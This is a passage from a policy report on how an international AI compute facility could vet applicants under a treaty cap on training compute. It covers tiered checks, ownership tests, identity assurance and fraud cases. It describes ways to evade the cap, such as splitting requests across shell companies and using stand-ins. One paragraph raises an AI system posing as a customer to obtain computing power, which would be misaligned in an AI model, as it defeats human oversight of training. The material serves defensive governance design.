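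These tiers also allow far too much compute for a strict cap. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. On such chips, Gateway's 10,000 GPU-hours would come to about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, above the level at which the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues requires approval. The largest award listed in BriCS's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*, 1.4 million GPU-hours, would come to about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the level at which the treaty bans training.

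The facility could keep a tiered system and use it to check the applicant as well as the science. The table shows one possible version, with tiers divided at the treaty's two limits and at an illustrative threshold of 25,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours in twelve months, all linked accounts together | Approximate FLOP | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6,900 | Up to 10^22 | Identity, eligibility and exclusion lists |
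| 6,900 to 25,000 | Up to 3.6 × 10^22 | Also owners, funding, team members and a description of the project |
| 25,000 to 690,000 | Up to 10^24 | Also enhanced due diligence: questions to the home state, an interview and release of time in stages |
| Above 690,000 | Above 10^24 | Refusal if the time is for a single training run; otherwise a separate review of each part |

The facility could release compute time in stages, as the British Innovator route did. Applicants who hadn't already used a Gateway award had to spend a month showing that their project was feasible and could be scaled up before UKRI gave them the full award. UKRI was testing technical competence, but the facility could use a similar trial month to compare the work with the application.

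Staff would also have to count extensions. A Gateway user who has used over 90% of an award can ask once for another 50%. If the facility copied this rule, an applicant admitted for 20,000 GPU-hours could end up with 30,000 without going through the checks that start at 25,000.

### Splitting one request into five

Any published threshold gives applicants a reason to split a large request into smaller ones that fall below it, a practice known as structuring. Suppose a developer wants 100,000 GPU-hours and expects to fail the checks that start at 25,000. It controls five companies in five member states, each with its own director and website. Each company proposes a different project, such as studying crop disease or translating legal documents, and asks for 20,000 GPU-hours.

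Every application is below the threshold, and so are the totals by company, director or country. The facility can detect the pattern only if it records who ultimately owns each company and adds up requests by owner. The total is then 5 × 20,000 = 100,000 GPU-hours, which is four times the threshold and about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP on H100s.

The developer could use the five allocations to train one model without linking the chips. The first company would train it for 20,000 GPU-hours, save the weights and hand them to the second, which would continue the training. This is slower than training on one large cluster, but it requires no unusual skill.

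Staff should keep a running twelve-month total of each company's allocations. If they counted only current allocations, a single company could take 20,000 GPU-hours every three months and reach 80,000 in a year. They should also count pending requests, because five applications may arrive on the same morning.

Some of the British rules would make splitting easier. Gateway doesn't limit how many applications an organisation or researcher can submit, as long as each project stands alone. When compute time is short, UKRI chooses partly at random among the best applications and gives priority to people who haven't used the service before. This shares a scarce resource fairly among honest researchers, but it favours anyone who can apply under several new names. For larger awards, UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* allows each person to lead only one application, though an organisation can still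 submit as many as it likes. Empire AI forbids individuals to keep several accounts, but this wouldn't stop someone from applying through several companies.

Adding up GPU-hours by owner can also link applicants who have nothing to do with each other. Forty departments of one university might each ask for 2,000 GPU-hours, and a state might own both a railway and a hospital. For universities, it would make more sense to add up by research group and funder. A high total should lead to the stricter checks rather than refusal, since a drug company may well have five subsidiaries with five real projects.

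The facility could also pick some small applications at random for a full check. Egan and Heim suggest that government investigators make similar spot checks on companies. Random selection is particularly useful against structuring, because each extra application raises the chance that at least one is picked. If staff fully checked one small application in ten, the chance of picking at least one of the developer's five would be 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. If the developer split its request into twenty parts of 5,000 GPU-hours, the chance would rise to 88%. Staff would still have to uncover the owner during the check.

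The entry rules should forbid splitting a request to avoid the checks, whatever the compute is for. American law makes it a crime to structure bank transactions to avoid reporting requirements, even if the money is clean. With a similar rule, the facility could close all five accounts once it proved that the developer had split the request to avoid the checks, without having to prove what the model was for.

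### Who does the checking

The applicant's home state knows the most about the applicant, because it has the company register, tax returns and court records and can compel a company to answer questions. The EU's gigafactories will give home states a large role. In return for their funding, the EU and member states will receive a percentage of each gigafactory's capacity over five years, and EuroHPC JU leaves it to each state to allocate its own share.

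But a home state sees only its own applicants. In the example above, each of the five governments would see one modest request for 20,000 GPU-hours. A home state also has a strong reason to approve its applicants without careful checks, because access for its researchers may be why it joined. If the government is the hidden principal, it would be vetting its own front company. A home state could also block people it dislikes, such as a critical academic or a competitor of a state-owned firm. If applications had to go through the home state first, the facility might never learn that these people had applied.

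The state that hosts the machines has police who can enter the building and courts that can punish fraud. It may know where users connect from, but it knows little about a company registered on another continent. It has an incentive to block applicants in doubtful cases, since a scandal would happen on its soil while a wrongful refusal would harm another country's researcher. It might also want to read the unpublished plans in applicants' files. And it could put its own needs first, as the British authorities reserve the right to do by pausing users' access to AIRR for urgent national requirements.

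Only the facility's own staff would see all the applications and all the hours used, so only they could add up the five requests. They would have no power to demand a tax return and no intelligence service to consult. They would tend to admit applicants if the members judged them on keeping the machines busy, and to refuse applicants if the members judged them on avoiding scandal. The British arrangement suggests that separating the office that admits users from the one that runs the machines would partly solve this problem.

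The facility shouldn't copy the peer review system Britain uses for its larger awards, at least not for sensitive projects. In that system, applicants each assess up to five of their competitors' proposals. UKRI uses separate pools of reviewers so that nobody can improve their own ranking by marking others down, but a front company would still receive up to five other teams' research plans.

The facility's staff should probably decide on each applicant, because they have the overall view, and no state would have the final say on its own applicants. The home state would answer specific questions by a deadline, such as whether a company exists and who owns it. Staff would treat a failure to answer as a red flag, much as the American rule on remote access does when a data centre withholds information. The host state could object in writing on grounds listed in the treaty.

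### Sharing information across borders

Banks and governments already exchange sensitive information about customers through financial intelligence units, the national offices that receive reports of suspicious transactions. The American unit is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. Egan and Heim describe the Egmont Group, through which 166 of these units shared intelligence and expertise in 2023. A bank in Lisbon that suspects a Canadian customer reports to the Portuguese unit, which can ask its Canadian counterpart for information.

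The facility could build a smaller network on the same pattern, with one contact office in each member state. To check the five companies, its staff would ask the office in the state where each company is registered who owns it. Each of the five offices would answer about only one company and wouldn't need to see the other applications. If a state habitually ignored questions, its own applicants would wait longer, which would give it a reason to reply.

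The precedent has limits because financial intelligence units deal largely with transactions that already look suspicious, whereas the facility would ask about every applicant above a certain size, and most of them would be innocent. This makes data protection harder. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a specific purpose for collecting personal data and allows no more data than that purpose needs. It also allows transfers to countries outside the EU and to international organisations only with adequate protection, a suitable safeguard or a narrow exception.

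Applicants' consent would be a weak legal basis for states to exchange information about them, because consent must be free and a researcher with no other lawful place to work can hardly refuse. The treaty should provide the legal basis instead. It should list the facts that states may exchange, set a date for deleting them, and forbid their use for any purpose other than vetting, such as tax investigations or commercial espionage.

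For many questions, the home state could answer yes or no without sharing the file. That isn't enough for adding up totals by owner, because staff must be able to tell when an owner named in Lisbon is the same person as one named in Toronto. States could replace the name with a code that they all calculate the same way, but an owner with two passports might then receive two codes.

Some information should not go to the home state. If NAISS suspects a breach of sanctions or export controls, it may inform the authorities in Sweden or in the user's home country. This is sensible for a Danish user, but if the user is a Belarusian exile working in Lund, a report to the Belarusian authorities could put relatives in danger. The facility's staff would therefore need the right to make their inquiries elsewhere.

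## Confirming an applicant's identity

The facility's staff must know who is applying before they can search an exclusion list or question the applicant's home state. Cloud companies already collect names, billing addresses, card details and IP addresses, but Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) warn in *Governing Through the Cloud* that customers can fake much of this. They still think identity checks are likely to be feasible if they are rigorous and concentrate on the few customers who want very large amounts of compute. A facility under a sixteen-chip limit would have many more applicants, most of them small, and couldn't give each one that much attention.

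### Firms, universities and ministries

Suppose the two-year-old drug-discovery company applies. Staff would start with an extract from the company register in its home country, which they should order themselves because an applicant can alter a copy. The extract shows whether the company still exists, and usually its registered address and current directors, which staff can compare with the form. Egan and Heim expect firms to have such information ready because their banks already ask for it.

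Company names are unreliable identifiers, since firms in two countries can share a name and any firm can change its own. A legal entity identifier (LEI) avoids this problem because it is a 20-character code that belongs to only one legal entity worldwide. Anyone can look it up in a free public database to find the entity's legal name, address and registration number. Many small firms and universities have no LEI, because regulators mainly require it for trading in financial markets, but the facility could ask them to get one.

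Staff also need proof that the person applying can legally commit the company with her signature. In some countries the register lists who may sign. Elsewhere she would need a board resolution or a power of attorney from the directors. Staff should confirm the document using contact details they have found independently, since someone who forges a resolution can also supply a false telephone number. Otherwise, an employee could obtain computing time in the company's name without its knowledge, and the company could later disown whatever she did with it. The signatory and the directors would then go through the checks for individuals, and staff would identify the beneficial owners separately.

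A university has a charter or founding law and is usually on a national list of recognised institutions. The professor who leads a project normally can't sign for the university, so staff would need a signature from its research or legal office. For a ministry, the state's contact office could confirm which official has authority to apply.

### Documents, faces and accounts

For individuals, the facility could adopt the *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which divide the work into three steps. If the doctoral student applies, staff first collect her name, date of birth, address and a government-issued number, which should be enough to distinguish her from everyone else. They then check that her passport is genuine and that its details match a reliable record, ideally the issuing authority's own. Finally, they check that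 the passport belongs to the person presenting it. NIST forbids using personal questions, such as asking for a previous address, for this last step.

NIST defines three identity assurance levels (IALs). It also grades documents as fair, strong or superior, depending on how carefully the issuer checked the holder and how hard the document is to forge. A bank account can count as fair evidence, while a passport with a digitally signed chip is superior.

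| Level | Evidence | Link between the evidence and the person | Intended to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | One item, which may be only fair | A code sent to a verified address can be enough | Mass automated sign-ups and invented identities |
| IAL2 | One superior item, two strong ones, or one strong and one fair | Face comparison, login to a digital identity, or a mailed code, among other methods | Basic forgery and stolen documents |
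| IAL3 | As for IAL2 | A supervised session on site, at which staff also take a biometric sample such as a face image | Advanced forgery and theft |

EU law has a comparable scale, with levels called low, substantial and high.

IAL1 is too weak for the facility because a developer could easily obtain enough identities to split a large request among them. A reasonable rule would be to require IAL2 for everyone and IAL3 for anyone on a project of more than 25,000 GPU-hours, the threshold for enhanced due diligence in the tiers suggested earlier. Applicants could complete an IAL3 check without travelling to the data centre, because NIST allows the examiner to attend by video if the applicant uses a kiosk that the checking organisation controls. Each member state's contact office could have one.

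A system that meets NIST's standard can still make many mistakes. NIST lets automated document checks accept up to 10% of forged documents and reject up to 10% of genuine ones. Face-matching software may reject up to one genuine person in 100 and match two different people up to once in 10,000 comparisons. For remote checks, software that looks for masks, photographs and similar tricks must let through fewer than 7% of these attempts.

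Suppose 1,000 honest people and five forgers apply, and the document check only just meets the standard. The check would reject about 100 of the honest people and four or five of the forgers. More than 95% of the rejected applicants would be honest, so staff should examine each rejected document themselves.

The facility must also make sure that the person it checked is the one who receives the account. Under IAL3, staff hand over or register the applicant's first login device, such as a security key, at the supervised session. If they do this later, they must first compare the applicant with the biometric sample they took. NIST also requires a notice to a verified address once the checks are complete, with instructions for a recipient who didn't apply. If an impostor had used a professor's identity, the professor could then object, unless the impostor had substituted another address.

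### How impostors have got through

The clearest recent evidence that identity checks can fail comes from employers who, like the facility, give remote access to people they may never meet. North Korea directs skilled IT workers to pose as nationals of other countries, take remote jobs and send their pay home to fund its weapons programmes. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) published a joint warning by several governments, *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026). American prosecutors have announced a series of cases against people who helped the workers, and the table compares three of these cases.

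| Announcement | Companies affected | Identities compromised | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025: five guilty pleas | More than 136 | More than 18 | More than $2.2 million |
| April 2026: two prison sentences | More than 100 | At least 80 | More than $5 million |
| October 2026: 14 people charged | More than 70 | No figure given | About $3 million |

The Hacker News' *Five Plead Guilty in U.S. for Helping North Korean IT Workers* (2025) gives the November figures, and the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* gives the April ones. The October case remains an allegation. National Law Review's *DOJ Makes Progress in Dismantling N. Korean IT Worker Fraud* gives the number of people charged, and Help Net Security's *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries* (2026) reports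 that agents also searched more than 40 suspected "laptop farms" in Texas. These are homes where helpers keep company laptops running so that the workers appear to be in the United States. Fortune reports that the FBI estimates the whole programme at between hundreds of millions of dollars and $1 billion over five years. All these figures count known or estimated successes, so nobody can work out from them what share of attempts employers stopped.

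Some of the workers used forged papers. IC3 tells companies to look for documents altered with image-editing software and for the same document used to open several accounts. Others used synthetic video. According to Skadden's *North Korean Remote IT Worker Fraud* (2026), applicants often attend interviews behind an AI-generated face. NIST considers every kind of remote check vulnerable to this in some way. It requires software that tests whether the picture comes from a real camera, and requires examiners on live video to make unpredictable requests, such as asking the applicant to move, but it doesn't expect these measures to stop every attack.

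A borrowed identity is harder to detect because the document and the face are both genuine. Three of the Americans who pleaded guilty in November 2025 had let foreign workers use their identities, and two of them took drug tests in the workers' place. One of the three, a serving soldier, received at least $51,397. The Hacker News reports that a Ukrainian broker in the same group of cases managed as many as 871 identities. The FBI now says that North Korean workers increasingly pay Americans to appear on camera and verify false identities, and seek out people who are short of money.

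IC3 recommends strict document checks and in-person interviews. Meeting an applicant defeats synthetic video and lets an examiner feel the passport as well as look at it. But IC3 reports in the same alert that stand-ins have met clients in person to win their trust. A willing stand-in with his own passport could pass even an IAL3 check. Staff would be more likely to catch him if they asked him to explain the project.

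Company papers can be just as misleading. In the April 2026 case, the two men set up American companies with no employees or operations so that the foreign workers would seem to belong to legitimate businesses. A register extract for any of these companies could have been genuine. According to the Justice Department, one of the workers used his access to take export-controlled data from a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

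These cases don't show how well IAL3 works, since many of the employers probably did much less checking than it requires. The facility might also face more determined opponents, because a state that wanted a large training run could spend far more on one false applicant than it could recover from a salary. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers may even need to commission intelligence reports on well-funded applicants who are trying to hide who they are.

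### What a university login proves

Research services often use federated login, which relies on universities to identify their own students and staff. An applicant chooses her university from a list on the facility's website, and her browser takes her to the university's login page. After she enters her password, the university's system sends the facility a signed message confirming the login, often with her name, email address and status at the university. The facility never receives the password. National federations of universities set the technical rules, and a service called eduGAIN connects the federations across borders.

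The university login is good evidence that the university lists the account holder as, say, a student. It is better evidence than the official email address that Britain's Gateway route asks for, because the university confirms the account at each login. It can also help after admission, since a student who leaves should eventually lose her account. But some universities are slow to close accounts, and some also give them to alumni and visitors.

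A university login doesn't show who is at the keyboard, or whether the university has looked at the student's passport. NIST (2025) sets separate assurance levels for identity proofing, for logging in and for passing a login between organisations. A university could therefore protect its accounts with security keys but do little to check who receives them. Identity federations have a common way for universities to declare how carefully they identified each person, but the facility would have to require universities to use it. A login also doesn't mean that the university has approved the project.

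Vouching has already failed in hiring. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security firm DTEX Systems, said that a growing number of staffing agencies unknowingly vouch for North Korean workers and claim to have done background checks (Lyngaas, 2026, *Two Americans sentenced to prison for North Korean tech worker scheme*). A university usually knows its doctoral students much better than an agency knows its contractors, but it may hardly know a visiting researcher who arrived last month. It also has its own reasons to want the project admitted.

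The facility should therefore accept the login as proof of affiliation and check identity separately. It could make an exception for universities that show how they examine documents and allow occasional audits. A university that vouched carelessly would lose the exception, and the facility would check its researchers' identities itself.

### Everyone with an account

The professor named on an application may never log in. Her students and postdoctoral researchers will write the code and start the training runs, and any of them could copy the finished model. On the Center for AI Safety's cluster, a project lead can add four collaborators without asking staff, and they get the same queue priority as the lead. If the facility checked only the lead's identity, an impostor could join the project later as a collaborator.

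At the facility, a project lead could still nominate new members, but each new account should stay inactive until its holder has been verified to the same identity level as the rest of the team. Staff would also check the new names against the exclusion lists and record who nominated them. New members should not use a colleague's login while they wait.

Staff should also assess the team as a whole. Suppose a project starts with a lead and four collaborators, and the lead replaces one of the four each month. After four months, only the lead remains from the team that staff assessed, even though each change was small. The facility could review the whole application once half the original members have left. Many ordinary laboratories would trigger this review at the end of the academic year, so it should be quick when the new members are students in the same department.

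A person who has passed once shouldn't have to start again for every project. NIST recommends letting people move up a level by adding evidence to an existing account. If each person has only one account, staff can also see when the same researcher appears on several projects. They could look for duplicate accounts by comparing each new face with all those on file. NIST permits up to one false match per 1,000 such searches, so enrolling 20,000 users could produce about 20 false alarms. NIST requires a human to review a match before anyone is refused because of it, since the match may be a twin.

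Identity checks should also prevent an AI system from obtaining computing power by posing as a customer. Requiring a legitimate legal entity behind every account, as Egan and Heim propose, seems too weak by itself, because a genuine company can be a shell, and an AI system that could complete forms and generate a convincing face might pass a remote check. Tying every account to someone an examiner has met in person would be safer, though an AI system could still pay a stand-in or take over an honest user's account.

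Honest users will also want AI agents to start jobs for them. The facility could give each agent a separate login under the responsible person's account, which would let staff tell the agent's jobs from the person's and shut off only the agent.

### Applicants with few papers

Strict identity checks are easiest for people from countries with modern passports and online registers. A researcher from a country whose passports have no chip needs more documents to reach the same level. A refugee may have left her documents behind, and the only authority that could confirm her details may be the government she fled. A real company may come from a country whose register exists only on paper or is years out of date.

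Face matching is probably a smaller problem than missing documents, which can exclude a person completely. NIST requires that error rates for any demographic group be no more than 25% higher than for the whole population. If the software wrongly rejected 1% of all genuine applicants, it could wrongly reject at most 1.25% of those with a particular skin tone.

NIST allows several alternatives for such applicants at the two lower levels. A trusted referee, an examiner with extra training, can handle cases that the normal process can't. If no reliable record exists, the referee may check whether the applicant's other documents agree with her strongest one. The organisation may accept expired documents. It can also let someone who knows the applicant vouch for her, once that person has passed an identity check at the same level or higher. The student's supervisor could do this, and her account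 would then record that he had vouched for her.

If a company's register entry is poor, staff could ask for tax records, audited accounts or a letter from the company's bank, which should have identified the company under its own know-your-customer rules. The contact office in the company's home state could also visit the premises. These checks all take longer than an online search, and a small company may struggle to pay for certified translations.

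Every alternative route also gives impostors another way in. NIST says each route should offer comparable assurance overall, which is sensible but hard to measure when one route relies on a chip and another on a supervisor's word. The facility could limit the damage by initially capping people admitted through the alternative routes at 6,900 GPU-hours, which on H100s stays below the treaty's approval level. Larger requests, and any project in a dangerous field such as virology, would still require a supervised session, and the facility should pay for the journey if the applicant can't.

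## Tracing who owns and controls a firm

A register extract and a passport can show staff that the drug-discovery company exists and that its director is who she claims to be, but not who can tell her what to do. Until staff know that, they can't add up the requests of companies with the same owner, and they might admit a company that belongs to someone on the exclusion list.

### Owners, parents and controllers

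A company's legal owner is whoever its share register names. For the drug company, this might be a holding company in Luxembourg that belongs to an industrial group in Osaka. One widow might hold 60% of the votes in the group. The group would then be the drug company's ultimate parent, and the widow would be the drug company's beneficial owner. Only a natural person can be a beneficial owner under the definition reproduced in Transparency International EU's *EU legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026).

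Some companies have an ultimate parent but no beneficial owner. If ten thousand small shareholders owned the Osaka group, none of them would control it. The American rule on remote access avoids this difficulty because it depends only on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters.

Control is the power to make a company's important decisions, and it doesn't require a majority of the shares. The European Union's *Article 53 Beneficial ownership through control* (2024) defines it as being able to exercise significant influence and impose relevant decisions. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) gives a more detailed definition. It requires EU states or citizens to control the company that leads each bid, and it counts anyone who could exercise decisive influence as a controller, even if they never have.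 The table pairs the main kinds of control in the tender with invented examples.

| Source of control | Example | Where staff would find it |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | An investor with 20% must approve every budget | Shareholders' agreement |
| Board seats | A minority shareholder appoints three of the five directors | Articles of association |
| Low turnout | A shareholder with 35% has cast most of the votes at the last three meetings | Minutes and attendance lists |
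| Loans | A lender supplies most of the company's money and can demand it back | Loan agreements |
| Contracts | One customer buys nearly everything under a fifteen-year agreement | Supply contract |
| Family ties | A brother and sister hold 30% each and vote together | Share register and voting records |

The EuroHPC JU treats only the power to appoint or remove senior managers and the power to approve the budget as enough on their own to establish control. It weighs other powers together. To count as control, a commercial relationship must last a very long time and give about as much control as shares would, so an ordinary loan from a foreign bank or a large foreign customer doesn't make a company foreign-controlled. None of these tests would reveal a hidden principal who holds no stake and pays the company for its computing time.

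### 25 percent, 50 percent and no percentage

Anti-money-laundering law usually sets the threshold for identifying a company's owners at about a quarter of the company. The EU's new regulation, which applies from July 2027, sets it at 25% or more of the shares, votes or other ownership interests. According to KG Legal, the old threshold was more than 25%, so someone with exactly a quarter could stay off the register. The European Commission will be able to lower the threshold to 15% for high-risk sectors.

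It is harder to decide how to count shares that someone holds through other companies. In October 2022 a law firm put this question to the European Banking Authority, which still listed it as under review in September 2026. The firm described three methods in use. One multiplies the percentages along the chain. Another, the rolling test, requires only that every link exceed 25%. The third, the dominancy test, is met when someone holds more than 50% of a company that itself holds more than 25% of the customer.

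The law firm objected that people can get around multiplication by adding layers. Suppose a man owns 60% of a company that owns 60% of a second company, which owns 60% of the applicant. He can outvote everyone else at each level, but multiplying the stakes gives him only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6%. The rolling test would catch him, but it would also catch someone who owns 30% of a company that owns 30% of the applicant. That person would receive 9% of the profits and might not control any decisions.

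German practice has been close to the dominancy test. Deloitte Legal explains that a person needs more than 50% at each upper level of the ownership chain and that multiplying the stakes across levels is not allowed. Two European registers could therefore name different owners for companies with the same structure.

The EU regulation combines multiplication with a check on control. Better Regulation's *Article 52 Beneficial ownership through ownership interest* (2024) requires companies to multiply the ownership percentages along each chain and then add the results. For chains that mix ownership with control, Better Regulation's *Article 54 Coexistence of ownership interest and control in the ownership structure* (2024) counts anyone who controls a company with a direct ownership interest in the customer as a beneficial owner, so extra layers of companies do not dilute that person's stake.

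American sanctions use an ownership threshold of 50%. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) freezes the property of people and organisations it calls blocked persons. Its *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014) extended the sanctions to companies in which several blocked persons together own 50% or more, even if those persons have no connection to each other. Crowell & Moring's *OFAC Changes Its Mind on Aggregate SDN Ownership* quotes OFAC's example of two blocked persons who each own 25%.

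If blocked persons own less than half of an intermediate company, OFAC disregards all of that company's holdings, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *OFAC Issues New Guidance on Entities Owned by Blocked Persons*. It does not multiply ownership percentages along the chain. Mondaq's *OFAC Revises SDN Ownership Guidance* adds that the rule covers ownership and not control. This makes the rule predictable, since a company with a complete list of shareholders can work out the answer in an afternoon. It also makes the rule easy to plan around, since a blocked person who owns 51% of a company can sell 2% and keep the right to appoint its directors.

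In the EU's control test for restricted calls, specialists examine who could influence a company's strategic decisions instead of applying a fixed ownership threshold. Applicants must first disclose every owner with at least 5% of the capital or votes, at each layer up to the ultimate owners. The specialists may examine even a small stake closely if it is the largest. This test is harder to evade than a fixed threshold, but it takes longer and gives applicants less certainty about the result.

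### One state fund, several answers

Suppose the drug-discovery company, A, has two corporate shareholders, B with 40% and C with 30%. The founders hold the remaining 30%. A state fund, S, owns 60% of B and 55% of C but does not appear on A's share register. Each share carries one vote, and decisions require a simple majority.

| Method | Calculation | Does it find S? |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply, then test each chain against 25% | 60% × 40% = 24%; 55% × 30% = 16.5% | No |
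| Multiply, add, then test against 25% | 24% + 16.5% = 40.5% | Yes |
| Multiply, add, then test against 50% | 40.5% | No |
| Count the whole stake of each company S controls | 40% + 30% = 70% | Yes, at either threshold |

The totals of 40.5% and 70% measure different things. If all three companies paid out all their profit, about 40 cents of each euro A earned would reach S. But when A's shareholders vote, B and C cast 70 of every 100 votes, and S decides how both vote. S can therefore choose A's management and tell it what to train.

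OFAC uses the method that gives the higher total. If S were under sanctions, B and C would be too because S owns more than half of each, and A would follow because B and C together own 70% of it. Multiplying the stakes gives 40.5%, which is below the 50% threshold, so anyone who used that method would wrongly clear A. The EuroHPC JU also counts whole stakes. In its example, a shareholder's entire 40% stake in a bidder counts as foreign because a foreigner controls that shareholder through a 60% holding.

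If S sold down to 49% of B and 49% of C, OFAC would disregard both companies, and the total would fall from 70% to zero. Multiplying and adding would still give 19.6% + 14.7% = 34.3%. Under the EU's control test, the answer would depend on who held the other 51% of each company. S would still be in control if thousands of small shareholders held it and rarely voted, but probably not if one family held it.

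State ownership also creates a problem for any form that asks for a natural person at the end of the ownership chain. The EuroHPC JU makes an exception for public entities, and the facility should do the same by letting applicants name a state as the final owner.

### The suspended Affiliates Rule

A foreign company on the US Entity List could set up a subsidiary that the listing didn't cover. BIS tried to close this gap in US export controls with an ownership test, the Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that BIS modelled the rule on OFAC's test. The rule covers foreign companies in which one or more listed parties own at least 50% in total, so stakes of 30% and 20% are enough. The definition in the Federal Register also counts stakes held through unlisted companies that are restricted only because of who owns them.

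The rule was in force for six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year on 10 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *US Formally Delays Affiliates Rule for One Year in US-China Pact* (2025) describes the suspension as a key American concession in a trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, the date to which the two governments had also extended the truce. The rule will return after that date unless BIS acts again. Its text may also change, because BIS has not yet considered the public comments on it.

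Until then, the older standard applies. According to Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025), it covers listed organisations and parts of them that are not legally distinct, such as branches. If S were on the Entity List, its listing alone would not currently restrict American exports to B, C or A. If the rule returned on 10 January, the restrictions would cover all three, even if their ownership had not changed. A facility whose members included both governments would need its ownership test in the founding treaty, so that neither government could give it up on its own as part of a deal.

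The Affiliates Rule also covers incomplete ownership information. An exporter may know that a listed party owns part of a customer but be unable to find out how much. National Law Review reports that the exporter would have to resolve that question, obtain a licence or confirm that an exception applies before going ahead. The facility's staff could likewise treat an unknown percentage as a reason to keep asking.

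### A test for the facility

The facility should use a control test and credit each owner with the full stake held by any company they control. Its staff need to know who could order A to hand over a finished model, and an owner's share of the profits is a poor guide to that. They could use 25% of the votes as the threshold for identifying owners and checking their names, since many companies have already collected this information for their banks.

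The full control test requires shareholders' agreements, minutes and loan documents, which is too much to ask of a company that wants a few thousand GPU-hours. For requests between 6,900 and 25,000 GPU-hours, staff could rely on the ownership chart and the count of votes. They would also look for vetoes, loans and contracts the company depends on if the request exceeded 25,000 GPU-hours or if something in the chart didn't make sense.

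Staff should use the result differently when adding up requests and when checking the exclusion list. For requests, they should link two companies only if the same person or body controls both. Otherwise, twelve unrelated start-ups would count as one customer if a venture fund owned 30% of each. For the exclusion list, it makes more sense to add up the shares of all listed owners, as OFAC does, because two banned companies could each take half of a new one. Staff should also refuse a company that a single listed party controls, even with less than half the shares.

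The EU's version needs changes before an international facility can use it. The EuroHPC JU adds up the stakes of all foreign shareholders, even if they come from different countries, which is sensible for a body protecting European infrastructure. But at the facility, a Brazilian and an Indian investor with 30% each would have no reason to vote together, so staff should combine stakes only when the owners belong to the same state or family or have agreed to act together. Staff should judge separately how a state's stake affects the applicant's independence.

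The EuroHPC JU also decides many doubtful cases against the bidder. It can classify a company as foreign-controlled when much of the ownership is foreign, even if no shareholder has stable control and majorities shift from vote to vote. A consortium bidding for a gigafactory may be able to replace a partner classified this way, but a start-up applying to the facility does not have that option. If the result is unclear, the facility should therefore ask more questions or make a smaller first allocation.

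The European Commission's *Ownership and control assessment* (2023) explains that applicants with a known foreign controller may still take part in restricted EU calls, including those of the European Defence Fund, under a guarantee that their member state approves. The drug company's home state could similarly guarantee that nobody from S would receive the trained model or the data, though this would offer little protection if the home state owned S.

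### What ownership registers can show

Many countries keep registers of beneficial owners, partly because of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). In March 2022, FATF strengthened its Recommendation 24, which requires governments to have adequate, accurate and up-to-date information about who owns companies. Governments must keep this information in a register or use an alternative that works as efficiently. FATF doesn't require them to let the public search it.

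The EU went further in 2018 by requiring its member states to open their registers to the public. On 22 November 2022, in cases about Luxembourg's register, the EU's Court of Justice struck down that requirement as a disproportionate interference with owners' privacy and personal data. Luxembourg, the Netherlands and several other states closed their registers to the public soon afterwards.

A 2024 EU directive gives access to registers of company ownership to people with a legitimate interest in preventing money laundering or terrorist financing, including journalists, campaigners and academics. Someone about to do business with a company can also qualify. The facility could apply on that basis, but a registrar might refuse because breaking a cap on AI training isn't money laundering. The facility's founding treaty should require members to give its staff direct access.

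The United States has narrowed its own register of beneficial owners. Companies began reporting their owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) in January 2024 under the Corporate Transparency Act. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted all companies formed in the United States, leaving only foreign companies registered to do business there required to report. A new Delaware company can therefore present a genuine certificate of incorporation without having reported any beneficial owner to FinCEN.

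Britain has had a free public register of people with significant control over companies since 2016, and for years almost anyone could enter a false name in it. On 18 November 2025 Companies House, the British registry, began requiring directors and the people listed in the register to verify their identity, with a twelve-month transition for existing companies. The checks make it harder to register an invented person, but they don't prove that the verified person is the real owner, since a willing stand-in can pass them.

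Registers are most useful when they differ from the applicant's account. If the drug company's chart lists the widow in Osaka and the Luxembourg register lists someone else, staff should ask why. Staff learn less from a match, since companies generally supply the register's information themselves. A difference may also be innocent, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) gives companies up to 28 days to report a change.

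### The Global Shell Games experiment

The book *Global Shell Games* (2014), by Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, reports a field experiment on how easily someone can obtain a company without proving their identity. The experiment tested corporate service providers, the firms that set up companies for clients. FATF's standards call for these firms to identify the people they work for.

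The researchers posed as consultants who wanted to form a company and sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 providers in over 180 countries. They assigned different versions of the email at random, so that differences in the replies would reflect the wording. In the basic version, the consultant came from a low-risk country such as Norway. Other versions suggested corruption or terrorist financing, mentioned FATF's rules, or offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

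Of the providers that replied, 48% didn't ask for proper identification and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. Providers in tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. The customer with apparent links to terrorism received fewer replies and fewer offers of an anonymous company. The apparently corrupt customer also received fewer replies, but the providers that answered were no stricter with him. Mentioning FATF's rules made no clear difference, but offering extra money made providers less likely to ask for certified documents.

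The researchers stopped before forming any companies, so some providers may have intended to ask for a passport later. Others may have ignored an email because they found it suspicious, and the percentages above exclude them. The experiment also predates FATF's 2022 revision and the British identity checks. Findley, Nielson and Sharman later used the same approach on banks in *Banking Bad?* and again found that providers paid little attention to how risky a customer looked.

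The experiment gives the facility a reason not to assume that someone has already identified a company's owner just because the company is based in a wealthy country. The method is also worth copying, and the facility could send its own staff and the members' contact offices a few invented applicants each year and count how many they stop.

### Tracing a company step by step

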